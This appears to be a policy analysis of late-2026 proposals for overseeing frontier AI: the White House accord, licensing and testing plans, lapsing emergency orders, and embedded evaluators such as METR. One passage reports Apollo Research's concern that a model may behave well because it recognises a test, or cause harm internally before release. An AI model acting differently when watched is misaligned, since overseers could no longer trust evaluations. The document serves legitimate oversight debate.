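Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It fits on one page, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Each company promises to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. Each also promises to bring in an independent auditor or evaluator and to have a committee of independent directors oversee the whole system.

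The accord names no government-appointed auditor and no common testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Until the companies agree on minimum standards, which are due by 31 January 2027, a clean audit at one company may mean less than at another. The signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. The accord covers the companies' own controls and does not change the NSA's classified test.

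On 30 November, executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for stricter limits. In *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) took this as an admission that the companies do not trust themselves to control what they are making.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, offered the most detailed plan, a law with five elements. Developers would have to assess the risks of models they use internally as well as those they sell, submit to testing, give evaluators the same access as employees, and wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop the next one. The government could also stop the training or use of a model whose abilities had outgrown its safeguards. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would do the testing, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

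In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed a series of capability thresholds, each of which a developer could pass only after showing that its safeguards were good enough. They admitted that applying such standards would "inevitably require some degree of judgment", but did not discuss what should happen when the evidence is secret.

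David Sacks, who now co-chairs the president's science council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies already in the lead. He argued that businesses with many small custom models cannot absorb the fixed costs that large laboratories can. An exemption for small models would answer most of this objection, though a small model that anyone can download may be dangerous too. Anthropic also has a new commercial reason to want predictable rules, because a listed company has to explain sudden shutdowns to its investors. It had sold shares to the public two weeks earlier, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*.

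Other critics think the plan is too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Less drastic proposals focus on testing and disclosure. The Congressional Research Service lists the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, which would require an evaluation of certain models before deployment, and a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, which would add independent audits and security tests. De Mooy also mentions the AI Incident Reporting Act, which would require the Commerce Department to tell congressional leaders about serious incidents reported to it.

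Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats from January, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If every member voted, they would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override a veto. Trump has "bristled" at anything that could hinder the industry, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). The administration could adopt some of the designs below without Congress, and Clayton's task force could recommend them in its coming report.

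### Public criteria, secret questions

De Mooy's proposed public screen, based on computing power or capability, would divide the NSA's process much as the nuclear commission divides its rule. Officials would update the screen as models change. Publishing the framework itself would be an easy start. In September, a coalition letter available from the advocacy group ARI (2026) asked Trump to publish it.

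Computing power is easy to count but says little about hacking. Altman and Brockman prefer "perplexity", which measures how well a model predicts the next word in a text. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities that the model gave to the N words that actually came next, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. If it improves to one in two, its perplexity falls to 2, so lower is better. Developers can calculate perplexity during training, which would give them early warning of a review. But companies would have to use the same text, and a company that wanted a good score could train its model on that text, so it might have to be secret. Predicting text well is also different from hacking well. Perplexity might be a reasonable way to choose which models the NSA tests, but it could not replace the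 test.

### Cleared testers in a civilian body

Cleared staff at the Commerce Department's testing centre, rather than the NSA, could run the secret test in a secure room while their colleagues published unclassified work. VandeHei wrote that the NSA is the only federal agency with the skill and staff to test the best models. That may be true now, but the NSA could lend the centre some of its people.

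The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, examined a plan to make the centre's evaluation compulsory before release. Under the plan, the centre could not block a model, and a developer could release one if the centre missed its deadline. The requirement's effectiveness would therefore depend on the centre's staffing, which is a serious problem on a budget of $10 million a year. The institute also thought that government testing could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors, because there are only about five frontier laboratories.

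A civilian body would have a smaller stake in the models than the NSA, but it would still depend on the agency for the hardest tasks and for knowledge of foreign hackers. It would also need more independence from the White House than the centre had in November.

### Emergency orders that lapse

*Check Before Launch*, a proposal for compulsory testing from the centrist think tank Third Way, says any decision to block or release a model should be "time-bound and reversible". Export controls already have a version of this. The Commerce Department can put an item in a holding category, 0Y521, normally for one year. It can extend that by up to two years if the government has asked other countries to adopt the same control.

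AI would need a much shorter limit. For example, Commerce could stop a model immediately but would have to lift the order after two weeks unless an official outside the department accepted its written reasons. The June restriction lasted 18 days, so it would have needed one renewal.

A time limit could also reduce the disagreement in the earlier calculation, where the regulator counted a cost of 4 and would act only if the probability of an attack was above 20%. Assuming that cost builds up evenly over 26 weeks, a two-week order would cost about 0.3. If engineers could repair the fault in that time, the order would still prevent a loss of 20, so the regulator should act at any probability above about 1.5%. The security agency's threshold would fall too, so both would now restrict a model even if an attack was "very unlikely" (5–20%).

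This depends on the order actually ending. If officials renew it as routinely as they renewed the pipeline directives, the cost returns to 4 and the disagreement resumes.

### Outside auditors and embedded evaluators

The Federation of American Scientists proposes having the Defense Department's research centres check the NSA. It compares this plan to FedRAMP, the programme under which approved assessors examine cloud services before federal agencies use them. Cleared officials would still make the final decision and could overrule the centres, but a second opinion would make it harder for them to miss an error. The federation acknowledges that another step takes time and money but considers this manageable.

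Embedded evaluators work inside the company instead. In October 2026, Anthropic gave laptops, offices and access to internal tools to six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information would help malicious people or is commercially sensitive, so the company lets evaluators see it and publish their conclusions. The NSA faces a similar problem with its own evidence.

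METR can publish without Anthropic's approval, but the company can remove customer data, legally privileged material and certain details of a model's design, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. If METR thinks a cut goes too far, it can say so publicly without revealing what the company removed. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. It admits the comparison is imperfect, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Bank examiners work for the government, whereas METR has access because Anthropic invited it. Evaluators with the least access, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, need the company's permission to publish, but those in the tier between SecureBio and METR do not, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level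 access*.

Embedded staff can find problems that the NSA's 30 days with a finished model may miss. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that a model might cause harm inside the company long before its release, or behave well because it recognises a test. Apollo tests models for a living and hopes to become an embedded evaluator, so it stands to benefit from the idea. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi complained that the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

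METR checks Anthropic, not the NSA, but its opinion could still help in a dispute with the government. Evaluators already inside the company in June could have tried Amazon's prompts on rival models the same day, and officials would have had less reason to dismiss their results than Anthropic's own.

### Cleared advocates and delayed publication

In Britain's closed hearings, a lawyer with a security clearance can challenge a secret file on a company's behalf. The United States has a limited equivalent. Since 2015, the secret court that approves foreign intelligence surveillance has been able to call on cleared lawyers when a case raises a new legal question. These lawyers argue for privacy and civil liberties but do not represent a client.

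Cleared advocates may work better for AI than for terrorism cases, because a developer's advocate could hire a cleared engineer to check whether other models can do what the developer's model does, without asking the developer anything. But the advocate needs someone to hear the argument, and export control law doesn't guarantee a hearing before a judge.

The government could also publish test results after a delay, which would partly address Hickok's complaint about secrecy. Open models may be only five to seven months behind the leading models, so a result too dangerous to publish in June may be harmless by the following January, when anyone can download a model with the same abilities. Officials could withhold any task that would still reveal how the NSA works.

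Error rates would be harder to establish, because the NSA probably rules on only a few models a year. If independent testers rechecked 20 rulings and found no mistakes, the upper end of the 95% interval for the error rate would still be about 17%. They could get a bigger sample by running the test on older models, whose abilities outsiders already know well.

### How the designs compare

The ratings are judgements based on the cases above.

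| Design | Protects sources | Lets companies plan | Corrects mistakes | Works within days | Can be shared with allies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public criteria with a secret annex | Yes | Yes, unless the annex changes | Only in the public part | No | The public part |
| Cleared civilian testers | Yes | Partly | Yes, by repeating tests | If they already have the model | Yes, with similar institutes |
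| Orders that lapse | Yes | They know the end date | At each renewal | Yes | The order, but perhaps not the reasons |
| Defense Department research centres | Yes | No | Yes, the NSA's | Probably not | Only with US permission |
| Embedded evaluators | Yes, they need no government secrets | Partly | Mainly the company's | Yes, once in place | Yes, through their reports |
| Cleared advocates | Mostly | No | Yes, in single cases | No | Rarely |
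| Delayed publication | If the delay is long enough | Partly, from past decisions | Yes, but late | No | Yes |

Some of these designs make up for one another's weaknesses. A lapsing order is fast but gives companies little idea of what will trigger it, while public criteria are slower but make the triggers clear. Embedded evaluators and cleared testers could supply the evidence for deciding whether to renew an order.

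### Conflicts that remain

An official who has to stop an attack within hours cannot hear the company's full answer before acting. A time limit on the official's order leads to an earlier hearing, but customers lose the service in the meantime, and warning them earlier would also alert the attackers.

To answer an accusation, a company sometimes needs a detail that would expose a source. If Anthropic were told that a Chinese service had used a particular account, it could check its records only if it knew which account. If Anthropic then closed the account, the service might notice and work out that someone was watching. An advocate can ask for a less detailed summary, but one that protects the source may be too vague for the company to answer.

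Companies want a threshold that stays the same, but a fixed one becomes less accurate as models, attackers and defences improve. Officials could promise to change it only on two dates a year. Companies could then plan around those dates, though they wouldn't know the new figures in advance, and a dangerous model released between those dates might escape review.

Even with better evidence, a government would also have to decide how many lost hours of hospital software are worth a given reduction in the chance of an attack. Allies face a further problem, because Washington can switch off an American model whatever list they have agreed on. A president could promise not to do so without consulting them, but the next president could cancel the promise unless Congress had made it law.
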